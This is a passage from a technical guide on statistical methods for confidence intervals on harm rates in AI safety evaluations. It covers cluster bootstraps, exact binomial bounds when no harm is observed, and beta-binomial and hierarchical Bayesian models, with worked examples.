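Increasing the number of replicates, B, reduces simulation noise. The share of replicates below the true 2.5th percentile has a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975/B), which is 1.6 percentage points for 100 replicates and 0.16 for 10,000. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend 9,999 or even 99,999 when computing time allows. For a ratio of two totals this takes seconds, because the analyst can add up each cluster once and resample the totals. But in the running example, even a million replicates would still draw on the same ten templates, and the interval's endpoints would converge to 0.021 and 0.185 whether templates like the tenth make up 2% or 25% of those that developers might write.

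### Bias-corrected and accelerated intervals

The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval uses the same resamples but takes its endpoints from percentiles adjusted for bias and skewness. The bias correction, z₀, measures whether the resampled ratios are centred on R. The acceleration, a, accounts for skewness by measuring how fast the standard error changes with the true ratio.

To find z₀, compute the share of resamples in which R* is below R, counting ties as half, and convert it to a normal quantile. In the running example the share is 54.2%, so z₀ = 0.106. The acceleration comes from the leave-one-out ratios of the jackknife. With M for their average,

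a = Σ(M − R₍₋ᵢ₎)³ / {6 × [Σ(M − R₍₋ᵢ₎)²]^1.5},

which gives 0.131. Almost all of it comes from template 10. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the adjusted percentile for each limit is

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/[1 − a(z₀ + z)]),

with z = −1.96 for the lower limit and +1.96 for the upper. If z₀ and a were zero, this would return 2.5% and 97.5%. Here it returns 8.3% and 99.84%, and the interval moves up to 0.031–0.219.

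The shift is in the right direction when a few templates cause most of the harm. However, only about one resample in 600 lies above the new upper limit, so with 1,000 replicates the limit would depend on one or two of them. BCa therefore needs at least 10,000 replicates when the data are skewed.

The method also requires K extra computations of the metric, which is trivial for ten templates but was too much for Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025). In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, they tested whether models' explanations mention the words that changed their answers. One of their metrics, the share of answer-changing word insertions that the explanation mentioned, is a ratio with a random denominator. They made 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets, and in one of them only 1.4% changed the answer of a large Qwen model. They clustered the insertions by original question,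 which gave up to 9,842 clusters per dataset, and evaluated 2,664 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. They used percentile intervals with 100 resamples instead, so the second or third smallest resampled value effectively set each lower limit.

The job-search company Indeed measured the benefit of BCa in a 2026 simulation using Cohen's κ, a ratio that corrects a classifier's accuracy for chance agreement. With five runs per input, BCa raised coverage from 93.9% to 94.2% for 100 inputs and from 94.3% to 94.8% for 200. Each gain is within the simulation's margin of error, though coverage rose in every comparison. Indeed warns that BCa's two corrections are least reliable in small, skewed samples, where they matter most. The running example is such a sample, since a second template like the tenth would change the acceleration *a* considerably.

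### Studentised intervals

The studentised bootstrap, or bootstrap-t, replaces the quantiles of the t distribution with ones estimated from the data. In each resample the analyst computes the ratio and its own standard error, s*, and records

t* = (R* − R)/s*.

If c₀.₀₂₅ and c₀.₉₇₅ are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* and s is the original standard error, the interval runs from R − s·c₀.₉₇₅ to R − s·c₀.₀₂₅. The lower percentile sets the upper limit because, when a sample's estimate is too low, the interval must extend further up to cover the true ratio.

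This corrects for both skewness and error in the estimated standard error. In the swaps from the bias calculation, replacing template 10 with a copy of cluster 1 gives a ratio of 0.0375 with a standard error of 0.012, so t* is −5.05. Replacing cluster 1 with a second template 10 gives a ratio of 0.142 with a standard error of 0.050, so t* is 0.84. A sample that misses the harmful template therefore gives an estimate that is too low and looks precise. The percentile interval does not account for this misleading precision.

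Resamples without template 10 are common, and many have values of t* below −5.05. Even if c₀.₀₂₅ were only −5.05, the upper limit would be 0.10 + 5.05 × 0.051 = 0.36, so the studentised interval extends at least that far, compared with 0.185 for the percentile interval. The two methods' upper limits differ by a factor of about two on the same data, which suggests that ten templates are too few to determine an upper limit reliably.

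For a ratio, each s* is cheap because the linearised residuals give it directly. A metric without a variance formula needs a jackknife inside every resample, which for ten clusters and 10,000 replicates means another 100,000 computations. Another difficulty is that s* can be zero. Five of the ten templates produced no harm, so one resample in 1,024 contains no harmful completions and has no usable standard error. Treating t* as minus infinity in that case is safer than dropping the resample. (If the original sample contains no harm, every resample is the same and no version of the bootstrap works.)

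### The wild cluster bootstrap

Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller proposed the wild cluster bootstrap for regression in 2008. It keeps every cluster in every sample and randomises the residuals instead. For a ratio, it works as a test of a proposed value θ:

1. Compute each cluster's residual around the proposed value, yᵢ − θxᵢ.
2. Multiply each residual by +1 or −1 at random. The whole cluster gets a single multiplier, as *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) explains, which preserves the dependence within it.
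3. Add the new residuals to the expected counts θxᵢ, and compute a ratio and a t statistic for the difference from θ.
4. Repeat, and find the share of samples in which the t statistic is at least as extreme as in the real data. This share is the p-value.

The 95% interval contains every θ with a p-value above 5%. As with Fieller's method, the analyst must test many values, but MacKinnon and colleagues expect this interval to perform better than either the studentised interval or one based on the bootstrap standard error. They recommend almost always running some version of the wild cluster bootstrap. The wild cluster bootstrap also never produces a zero denominator, because it keeps the numbers of conversations fixed.

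With few clusters, there are few distinct bootstrap samples. Ten clusters have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of signs, so an analyst can compute the t statistic for every one. At θ = 0.20, the upper limit of the normal interval, 124 patterns give a t statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 12%, so the bootstrap interval extends beyond 0.20.

At θ = 0, each residual is the number of harmful completions. Changing the sign of a zero has no effect, so the five templates without harm drop out and only 32 sign patterns remain. The actual data and the version with every sign flipped are the most extreme, which gives a p-value of 2/32, or 6.25%. No dataset with harm in only five clusters could give a lower p-value in this test. Software that counts only patterns strictly more extreme than the data would report a p-value of zero. For fewer than about 12 clusters,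 MacKinnon and colleagues advise using multipliers with six possible values instead of two, which avoids most ties. More multiplier values don't help with very heavy tails, since *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the standard version fails when the variance is infinite.

### Resamples with a zero denominator

A conditional metric can have a zero denominator in a bootstrap resample, whereas a harm rate cannot, because its denominator counts every conversation. For example, if an agent finishes five cases in each of two clusters and none in the other eight, and the attack succeeds in two of the finished cases in one cluster and three in the other, the success rate among finished cases is 5/10 = 0.50. But 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of resamples of ten clusters include neither of those two, and the ratio is then 0/0.

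Many analysts drop such resamples. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does so for a metric that compares a model's confidence on right and wrong answers, which is undefined if a resample contains only one kind. In the example above, every remaining ratio lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the percentile interval is 0.40 to 0.60. This is narrower than the interval for ten independent cases, about 0.24 to 0.76, although the ten cases come from only two clusters. The rate can't be estimated from the 11% of resamples that were dropped, so leaving them out removes evidence of uncertainty. If the analyst counted them as 0 when finding the lower limit and as 1 when finding the upper, the interval would be 0 to 1.

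Economists face the same problem when a policy affects only a few clusters. *Finite-Sample Inference for the Difference-in-Differences Estimator via Dual-Margin Permutation* (Halkiewicz and Kałuża, 2025) cites Bruce Hansen's warning that discarding resamples without any affected clusters can bias the variance estimate. Hansen's *Standard Errors for Difference-in-Difference Regression* argues for the jackknife instead.

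In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions together with misleading passages. Among the questions a model had answered correctly without any passage, the main metric was the share on which it switched to the wrong answer that the passage supported. The denominator ranged from 388 to 512 of the 959 questions. In each of 10,000 resamples, they drew 489 clusters of related questions and recomputed the numerator and denominator. If the denominator was zero, they treated the ratio as undefined and excluded that resample from the affected interval. They included a model in the analysis only if its correctly answered questions came from at least 20 clusters.

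The minimum applies to the original data, not to each resample, and it makes exclusions very rare. If m of K clusters contribute to the denominator, the chance that a resample includes none of them is (1 − m/K)^K, which is less than e⁻ᵐ. This bound is about 2 in a billion for m = 20 and 5% for m = 3. All six models met the minimum, and all 10,000 resamples were valid for both main comparisons.

A minimum can still introduce selection because it determines which models get an interval. An agent that rarely finishes its tasks would drop out of a table of conditional attack rates, leaving only the more capable agents. As with Fieller's intervals, the developer should fix the rule in advance and also list the agents that failed to meet it.

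The same study shows how much the definition of a cluster affects the confidence interval. False passages misled models 46.1 percentage points more often than true passages about the wrong year, place or entity. With 489 clusters, the 97.5% interval for this gap was 41.9 to 50.0 points. When Wang and colleagues merged clusters that shared source documents or sources for the wrong options, 132 groups remained, and the interval widened to 30.0 to 57.1 points. One group held all 400 questions about minimum wages, or 42% of the total, and about 37% of resamples would have left it out.

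### Resampling repeated answers

When a model answers each prompt several times, an analyst can resample the prompts, the answers or both. Indeed tested these options on a simulated classifier with four labels and a true accuracy of 70%. For each design, it generated 2,000 datasets and drew 5,000 resamples from each. The table shows coverage for 200 inputs, with the average interval width in brackets.

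| What the bootstrap draws | 2 runs per input | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, keeping all their runs | 95.0% (0.090) | 94.8% (0.075) | 95.2% (0.059) |
| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.7% (0.110) | 98.7% (0.095) | 98.9% (0.078) |
| Inputs, then a single run from each | 99.6% (0.127) | 100.0% (0.127) | 100.0% (0.127) |
| Inputs, using the most common label | 95.3% (0.126) | 6.7% (0.109) | 0.0% (0.089) |

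An ordinary bootstrap with only one run per input had 96.0% coverage and an interval width of 0.127. Resampling inputs and keeping all the runs of each one drawn was the only approach that gave accurate coverage and made full use of the extra runs. The pattern was the same for 100 and 400 inputs.

Redrawing the runs within each input counts the sampling noise twice, because the input averages already include it. The intraclass correlation in the simulation was about 0.025, so the variance of one input's average over five runs is 0.025 + 0.975/5 = 0.22 of the total variance. Redrawing the runs adds 0.975 × 4/25 = 0.156, which should widen the interval by a factor of √(0.376/0.22) = 1.31. The widths in the table have the same ratio.

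Such a low correlation exaggerates the difference between the methods. Qiu found a correlation of 0.74 for variants of the same template in GSM-Symbolic, and at that value the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.03. Redrawing answers within templates would then do little harm, but it still wouldn't help.

Taking the most common label fails because it measures the accuracy of the majority rather than of a single run. If each run is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, so the interval settles around the wrong value. The same mistake would be serious in a safety test. A model with a 10% chance of giving a harmful answer to every prompt gives a harmful majority in three runs only 2.8% of the time, but at least one harmful answer 27% of the time. These two figures suit different deployments, but neither estimates the harm rate per answer, which is 10%.

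Indeed then applied the method to real questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, comparing accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning. On mathematics, running each question five times instead of once narrowed the interval for the accuracy difference by 54% for Qwen 3 8B but only 3% for Gemma 3 12B, whose variation was almost entirely between questions. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs per question, which is enough to estimate the correlation and decide whether more are worthwhile.

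In these simulations, a formula based on the normal curve did as well as the cluster bootstrap, with 94.7% coverage for 200 inputs and five runs. The simulations all had at least 100 independent inputs, so they don't show that the cluster bootstrap works with ten templates. The paper cites earlier work by Field and Welsh, who found that the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance with far fewer clusters.

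### The evalci library

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that implements the cluster bootstrap in its function `cluster_ci`, which resamples whole clusters. The library reads a table with one row per answer, giving the item, model and score, and accepts output from two common evaluation tools. For unclustered data, the library provides percentile and BCa intervals, as well as Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. Other functions compare models, correct for multiple comparisons and estimate how many items a test needs.

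Chandrahas describes no option for a ratio of two totals, a studentised interval or a wild cluster bootstrap. The lack of a ratio option need not matter for harm per conversation. If each row is a conversation and its score is the number of harmful completions, the average over all rows is the pooled ratio. A rate among finished tasks is harder to handle this way, because deleting the rows for unfinished tasks also deletes any cluster in which the agent finished nothing, and the resamples then no longer reflect the chance of a zero denominator. An analyst who needs such a rate can write the five-step algorithm in about ten lines of code and keep the empty clusters.

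The paired tests in `evalci` for comparing two models treat items as independent, so they don't account for clustering. If both models answered the same prompts, the analyst can instead subtract their scores row by row and pass the differences to `cluster_ci`.

Chandrahas checked most of the library's results against an established statistics package and tested bootstrap coverage on 200 synthetic datasets. With 200 datasets, an estimated coverage near 95% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the test could reveal a programming error but not reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 93%.

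## Intervals when harmful outputs are rare or absent

Suppose a developer tests a model on 60 templates, with ten conversations from each, and none of the 600 conversations contains a harmful output. The delta method and the cluster bootstrap then give an interval of 0 to 0. The jackknife does too, because the ratio stays at zero whichever cluster is left out.

The model may still produce harmful outputs. If its true harm rate were 0.1% and conversations were independent, it would produce no harmful outputs in 55% of tests like this one. The three methods fail because they estimate uncertainty from variation in the data, and these data have none. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows intervals collapsing in the same way on a real 20-question test of tool use. A useful interval requires a probability model for the outcomes.

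### The rule of three, Clopper–Pearson and Wilson

For independent yes-or-no outcomes the calculation is short. If each of n conversations has probability p of being harmful, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. For 600 conversations, it gives a one-sided upper bound of 0.50%. A one-sided bound suits a safety claim because the reader wants to know how high the rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit, which raises the limit to 0.61%.

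The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this idea to any count. With y harmful conversations, its upper limit is the p at which y or fewer would occur in only 2.5% of samples, and its lower limit is the p at which y or more would occur in only 2.5%. The interval's coverage is never below 95%, but it is often wider than necessary. Kaur's interval for the Claude 2 model card, 0.33% to 3.09%, is a Clopper–Pearson interval.

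Wilson's interval relies on the normal curve but, like Fieller's, computes the standard error at each proposed value instead of at the estimate. It keeps every p for which

(observed rate − p)² ≤ z²·p(1 − p)/n.

For the Claude 2 data, the Wilson score interval runs from 0.48% to 3.09%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* prefers it to the Clopper–Pearson interval because it is narrower. When no harmful outputs are observed, the Wilson interval's upper limit is z²/(n + z²), so the interval doesn't collapse to a single point at zero.

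Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound (z = 1.645) for 600 conversations with no harmful outputs is 0.45%, below the exact bound of 0.50%. A model with a harm rate just above 0.45% would produce no harmful outputs in 600 conversations 6.7% of the time, so Wilson's bound can fall below the true rate more often than the nominal 5%. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) attributes the general difficulty of one-sided intervals to the skewed distribution of the estimate. The exact bound avoids the problem and is just as easy to compute. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, on adverse events in medicine, also recommends the exact binomial method when events are few or absent.

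### Intervals with an effective sample size

To allow for clustering, Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed a simple modification of the binomial interval for survey data. In limited simulations its coverage was better than that of intervals based on the normal curve, a logit transformation or a Poisson approximation. Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, sets out the calculation:

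1. Divide p(1 − p) by the cluster-robust variance of p to get the effective sample size.
2. Multiply it by the squared ratio of two t quantiles, one with n − 1 degrees of freedom and one with the number of clusters minus the number of strata. This allows for a variance estimated from few clusters.
3. Multiply the result by p to get an effective number of events.
4. Compute the Clopper–Pearson interval from these two numbers, which need not be whole.

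For the running example, assume that no conversation had more than one harmful completion. The effective sample size is 0.09/0.00261 = 34.5, and the t adjustment reduces it to 26.2, which gives 2.6 effective events. The interval is about 0.02 to 0.28. Its lower limit stays above zero without a log transformation, and its upper limit is higher than the 0.216 from the delta method with a t quantile. The same substitution works in Wilson's interval, as *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* explains.

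With no events, the formula for the effective sample size gives 0/0. Ward's program then uses the actual sample size, which removes the correction for clustering. In Ward's example from a survey of visits to American doctors, none of 376 visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved congestive heart failure, and the interval is 0 to 0.98%, the same as for 376 independent visits. For Hispanic women aged 65 and over, the program reduced 440 visits to an effective sample size of 119, a factor of 3.7. The same factor would raise the upper limit for the men to 3.6%. The program flags zero estimates for review by a statistician, which is a sensible rule for safety reports too.

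An effective sample size can sometimes be calculated even when no failures are observed. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* uses one in the exact formula for zero failures, to allow for patients who drop out before the end of follow-up. Investigators can calculate it by counting the patients who remain. An evaluator who observes no harmful outputs has no comparable count to use for the design effect, which depends on how harmful outputs would have clustered if there had been any.

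### Sixty clusters without harm

The outcomes in the 60-template evaluation don't vary, so the analyst can't estimate the intraclass correlation ρ from the data and has to assume a value. The table gives the one-sided 95% upper bound for several values of ρ, including Qiu's estimates for SWE-bench Verified (0.03) and GSM-Symbolic (0.74).

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound |
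|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 0.50% |
| 0.03 | 1.27 | 472 | 0.63% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 316 | 0.94% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 109 | 2.7% |
| 0.74 | 7.66 | 78 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 4.9% |

At ρ = 0.5, the rule of three gives 2.75%, slightly more than the exact formula gives. The highest bound is nearly ten times the lowest, and the results provide no basis for choosing between them.

The bound of 4.9% can also be justified without using ρ. Let q be the probability that a new template produces harm in at least one of its ten conversations. None of the 60 templates did, so the exact bound for q is 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%. The pooled ratio cannot exceed q, however strongly the conversations in a template resemble each other, because a template without harm adds nothing to the numerator and any other template adds at most ten harmful conversations out of ten.

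This argument requires yes-or-no outcomes and clusters of equal size. If harmful templates could be five times as large as the average template, the pooled ratio could reach 5q and the bound would rise to 24%. The mean of cluster ratios cannot exceed q, whatever the cluster sizes, because no cluster's ratio exceeds 1. Both bounds also require the 60 templates to be an independent sample of the templates that matter. Even then, the sample could miss a small group of templates that always fail.

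Test design affects the bound more than the choice of formula does. If the 600 clean conversations had each come from a different template, the bound would be 0.50% without any assumption about ρ. To show that the harm rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 templates that produce no harmful outputs. More conversations from those templates do not reduce that number unless the developer can justify a value of ρ below 1.

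### One harmful template

In principle, ρ can be estimated from a few harmful outputs, but the estimate can depend on a single template. Suppose one of the 60 templates produces one harmful conversation out of ten, and the others produce none. The standard analysis-of-variance estimate of ρ is then zero, so the effective sample size is 600 and the one-sided upper bound is 0.79%. If all ten of that template's conversations had been harmful, the estimate would be 1, the effective sample size would be 60 with one effective event, and the bound would be 7.7%.

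The difference is partly justified, because the second model did produce ten times as much harm. But the first model's estimate of zero is no evidence that other harmful templates would fail only occasionally. Counting templates instead of conversations gives one failure in 60 for both models, so the bound that doesn't depend on ρ is 7.7% for both.

### The beta-binomial model

A Bayesian analysis replaces the single assumed value of ρ with a probability distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* proposes a model in which each cluster t has its own rate θₜ, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1:

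θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)).

Here θ is the average rate over clusters and d controls how closely the clusters' rates gather around it. The variance of θₜ is θ(1 − θ)/(1 + d), so the intraclass correlation is

ρ = 1/(1 + d).

Given θ and d, the number of harmful conversations in a cluster follows a beta-binomial distribution. The analyst also needs a prior distribution for each parameter, describing what is plausible before the data arrive. The paper uses a uniform prior for θ and a Gamma(1, 1) prior for d, which has a mean of 1. It fits the model by importance sampling:

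1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors.
2. Weight each pair by the probability that it gives to the observed counts, multiplied over all clusters.
3. Draw from the 10,000 values of θ with replacement, in proportion to the weights.
4. Take percentiles of the result. The 95th is a one-sided upper limit.

The resulting range is a credible interval, meaning that it has a 95% probability of containing θ, given the model and the priors. The paper also reports tests of the interval's coverage over repeated samples, which is a different property. For the 60 harmless templates, the upper limit is about 2.9%.

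With a uniform prior, only about 300 of the 10,000 draws have θ below 3%, so most draws are wasted on rates that the data rule out. The limit therefore has a simulation error of about 0.2 percentage points. A million draws reduce this to 0.02 points and still take little time.

The beta-binomial limit can differ from the effective-sample-size bound even when both use the same ρ. The model gives a template of ten conversations this probability of showing no harm:

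(1 − θ) × [1 − dθ/(d + 1)] × … × [1 − dθ/(d + 9)].

At d = 1, or ρ = 0.5, this is about 1 − 2.93θ for small θ. Each template therefore counts as 2.93 independent conversations, while the design effect gives only 10/5.5 = 1.82. With d fixed at 1, the upper limit is 1.7% instead of 2.7%.

ρ describes only the variance of the cluster totals, while the chance of a clean result depends on how often a cluster's total is exactly zero. Under the beta distribution with d = 1, many templates fail occasionally, so a sample of 60 is likely to include some harmful outputs. If harm came only from a few templates that failed about half the time, ρ would be nearly the same but a clean result would be more likely. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no distribution of cluster totals with ρ = 0.5 can justify a bound above 2.74%. The effective-sample-size bound is therefore close to the worst case for a given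 ρ, and the beta-binomial limit is lower because it relies on stronger assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

The R function *clusterpci* computes a frequentist interval for clustered data of this kind, although *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* states that its authors knew of no readily available method. The function uses the number of events and the size of each cluster to compute a score interval related to Wilson's. But no method can estimate the dependence between harmful outputs from a dataset that has no harmful outputs.

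### Hierarchical models and HiBayES

The beta-binomial model has one level of clusters, whereas safety data often have several. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* is a software package for Bayesian models with several such levels. In a typical model, each group has its own log-odds of success, which come from a normal distribution around the value for the level above:

log-odds for group j ~ Normal(μ, σ).

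The model estimates μ and σ together with each group's own rate. It pulls the estimated rate for a group with little data towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. A template with no harm in ten conversations would get an estimated rate above zero, because harm in other templates makes some harm likely in this one too.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) also combined this structure with a beta-binomial distribution. It tested four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, usually with ten attempts per task. The models tended to pass all their attempts at a task or fail them all, and the beta-binomial version fitted these results better than a binomial one. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) found the same for a mathematics competition and a tool-use benchmark, where standard approaches substantially understated the uncertainty.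 A safety benchmark would show a similar pattern if a model refused every variant of most templates and complied with every variant of a few.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap on smaller and larger amounts of data. Estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data under the hierarchical model than under the bootstrap. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate when data are scarce, because an estimate that depends mostly on its prior will also be stable.

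### Several harmful completions per conversation

When a conversation can contain several harmful completions, an analyst can replace the beta-binomial with a gamma-Poisson model. Cluster i has its own rate λᵢ per conversation, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean θ and shape k, and its total is a Poisson count with mean λᵢxᵢ. Averaging over the possible rates gives a negative binomial distribution with

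mean θxᵢ and variance θxᵢ + (θxᵢ)²/k.

A small k means rates differ greatly between clusters. For the running example, setting the sum of squared residuals equal to this variance gives 20 + 58/k = 94, so k is roughly 0.8.

A cluster of ten conversations produces no harm with probability (1 + 10θ/k)^(−k). Setting the chance of 60 such clusters to 5% gives the upper bound for any assumed k:

| k | Standard deviation of cluster rates divided by their mean | Upper bound, harmful completions per 100 conversations |
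|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 15 |

As k decreases, the bound hardly changes until k is very small, and then it rises without limit. A count has no maximum in this model, so an extremely rare template could produce enough harm to dominate the average. For yes-or-no outcomes, counting clusters gives a ceiling of 4.9%. A similar ceiling for counts requires a maximum number of harmful completions per conversation. If a conversation has five turns and each can contain at most one harmful completion, the ceiling is 5 × 0.049, or 24 per 100 conversations. A developer who finds this too high to be useful could instead report the share of conversations with any harm, which has the 4.9% ceiling.

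### How far the priors determine the upper limit

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses uniform priors for performance so that the data alone determine the error bars. That description is reasonable when successes and failures are both common, but in the 60-template evaluation the prior on d largely determines the limit. The table shows how the limit changes with the mean of that prior when the prior on θ stays uniform.

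| Prior mean of d | Prior median of ρ | 95% upper limit for θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 0.59 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.65% |

The paper's robustness checks varied the true success rates but always drew d from the prior that the model assumed, so they don't test this sensitivity. A mean of 10 corresponds to the prior that Luettgau and colleagues used for the GAIA tasks, but they did not intend that prior to represent all the variation between clusters, because their model had other terms for differences between tasks.

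When no harm is observed, a change in the model's posterior distribution for ρ can be mistaken for evidence about clustering. With a prior mean of 1 for d, the median of ρ rises from 0.59 to 0.72 after 600 harmless conversations. It rises because the uniform prior gives high probability to substantial rates of harm, and at those rates, seeing no harm is more likely if clustering is strong.

The upper limit also depends on the prior for the average rate. If the 600 conversations are independent, a uniform prior gives a limit of 0.50%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common default, gives 0.32%.

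Priors designed for ability tests can be badly wrong for rare harms. In several of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues give the overall log-odds a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This puts 95% of the probability on rates between 12% and 88%, and a rate of 1% is 4.6 standard deviations from the mean. If 600 independent conversations produce no harmful outputs, the most probable log-odds under this prior correspond to a harm rate of about 0.8%, which is higher than the exact upper bound of 0.5%.

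Their prior for the differences between domains could cause the opposite error, making the interval too narrow. It is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1, under which a domain one standard deviation above the average would probably have odds at most 22% higher. Their example had thousands of answers, which were enough to override this prior. If the same prior were applied to templates with only a handful of harmful outputs, the data would not override it, and the estimated differences between templates would be close to zero.

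Luettgau and colleagues answer the general objection that priors are subjective by noting that the analyst states them openly, so others can criticise them. They also recommend prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates data from the priors and judges whether the data look plausible. Such a check would show that the log-odds prior implies an expected failure rate of roughly half of all prompts. The check is less useful for d, because evaluators rarely know how much clustering is plausible for harms they have never observed.

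Sensitivity analysis is a better way to handle the clustering parameter. The analyst repeats the calculation over a range of priors or values of ρ and reports the value at which the conclusion changes. For the 60 templates, the claim that the harm rate is below 1% holds only if ρ is at most 0.11, while the claim that it is below 5% holds for any ρ. Because variants of a template tend to succeed or fail together, the evaluation doesn't support the 1% claim. An earlier model's failures on the same templates could serve as the pilot in Qiu's method, though safety training may change how failures cluster as well as how often they occur.

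### Recovering the pooled ratio

In the beta-binomial model, θ corresponds to the mean of cluster ratios (0.058 in the running example), not to the pooled ratio (0.10). HiBayES models can similarly give equal weight to groups of questions of different sizes. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated accuracies of 0.47 and 0.84. Their overall estimate lies midway between the two, whereas the average over all questions is 0.78. They consider the midpoint intuitive. It is the right summary if coding and reasoning matter equally, but it doesn't estimate accuracy on the dataset's mix of questions.

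Averaging the clusters' posterior mean rates, weighted by each cluster's number of conversations, can recover the pooled ratio. Given θ and d, the posterior mean rate of cluster t is (dθ + yₜ)/(d + xₜ). In the running example, again assuming at most one harmful completion per conversation, d = 1 and θ = 0.058 give a reweighted rate of 0.100.

The interval takes more work than the estimate. Reweighting draws of the ten observed clusters' rates gives an interval for those ten templates only, which omits the uncertainty from sampling templates. To cover new templates, the analyst has to simulate new clusters, each with a size and a rate, and divide their total harm by their total number of conversations. The model must also let the rate depend on cluster size, for example by including the logarithm of size as a predictor. If rate and size are modeled as unrelated, the simulated pooled ratio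 will again converge to the mean of cluster ratios. Ten clusters provide little information about this relationship, so the prior on its strength would need its own sensitivity analysis.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a similar calculation from a safety study. The study compared how people with help from language models and people with only the internet performed on five laboratory tasks. The investigators fitted a hierarchical model, simulated outcomes for each participant and task, and calculated the ratio of success rates from those outcomes instead of taking it directly from a model parameter.

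Clusters can be weighted by their share of real use here too, as described earlier. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises both Miller's method and HiBayES for not specifying an operational profile, meaning how often each kind of task arises in deployment. For a test with no harmful outputs, such weights can raise the upper bound considerably. If half of all real requests resembled just five of the 60 templates, those five would provide almost all the evidence about that half. Counting templates as trials, the upper bound for that half alone would be 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

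## Samples in which a few clusters hold most of the harm

In the running example, template 10 supplies 14 of the 20 harmful completions, and leaving it out lowers the pooled ratio from 0.10 to 0.04. The true ratio depends on how common such templates are, and the analyst has seen only one. If they make up 2% of the templates that developers might write, a sample of ten has a 17% chance of containing exactly one. If they make up 25%, the chance is 19%, so the analyst can hardly distinguish between the two cases from this sample. But if the other templates resemble clusters 1 to 9, the true ratio is 0.054 when such templates make up 2% and 0.16 when they make up 25%.

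### Low estimates that look precise

Harm totals are usually skewed, because most templates produce little harm and a few produce a lot. A sample with unusually few harmful templates therefore has both a low ratio and a low standard error. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) shows that this correlation between an average and its standard error doesn't weaken as the sample grows, so the t statistic is twice as skewed as the average, in the opposite direction.

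Hesterberg argues that one very large count is a reason to extend the interval upwards, rather than to discount the count and extend the interval downwards. A large count shows that the population has a long upper tail, and the interval has to allow for samples that included too little of it. In one mildly skewed example, a correct 90% interval extends 1.13 standard errors below the estimate and 2.75 above it. The normal interval extends 1.64 each way, and the percentile bootstrap interval extends 1.43 below and 1.81 above.

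When data are skewed, the error rates of the ordinary t interval approach their intended values very slowly as the sample grows. For data from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2, the interval needs about 5,000 observations before the error rate on each side is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. The required sample size grows with the square of the skewness.

The ten residuals in the running example have an estimated skewness of 2.1. With ten numbers, the formula used here cannot give an estimate above 2.3, however skewed their population is, so the true skewness could be far higher.

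### Harmful clusters missing from the sample

Suppose all templates have the same number of conversations. In 2% of them the model produces 2 harmful completions per conversation, and in the rest it produces 0.01. The true ratio is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0498.

If a developer samples 50 templates, the probability that none is extreme is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The table shows the t interval for each number of extreme templates in the sample, assuming each template's own rate is known exactly.

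| Extreme templates in the sample | Probability | Estimated ratio | 95% interval | Contains 0.0498? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 0.010 | 0.010 to 0.010 | No |
| 1 | 37.2% | 0.050 | −0.030 to 0.130 | Yes |
| 2 | 18.6% | 0.090 | −0.022 to 0.202 | Yes |
| 3 | 6.1% | 0.129 | −0.006 to 0.265 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.169 | 0.014 to 0.324 | Yes |

The interval is too high only if the sample contains six or more extreme templates, which happens about once in 2,000 samples. Coverage is therefore just under 64%, and nearly all the intervals that miss underestimate the harm.

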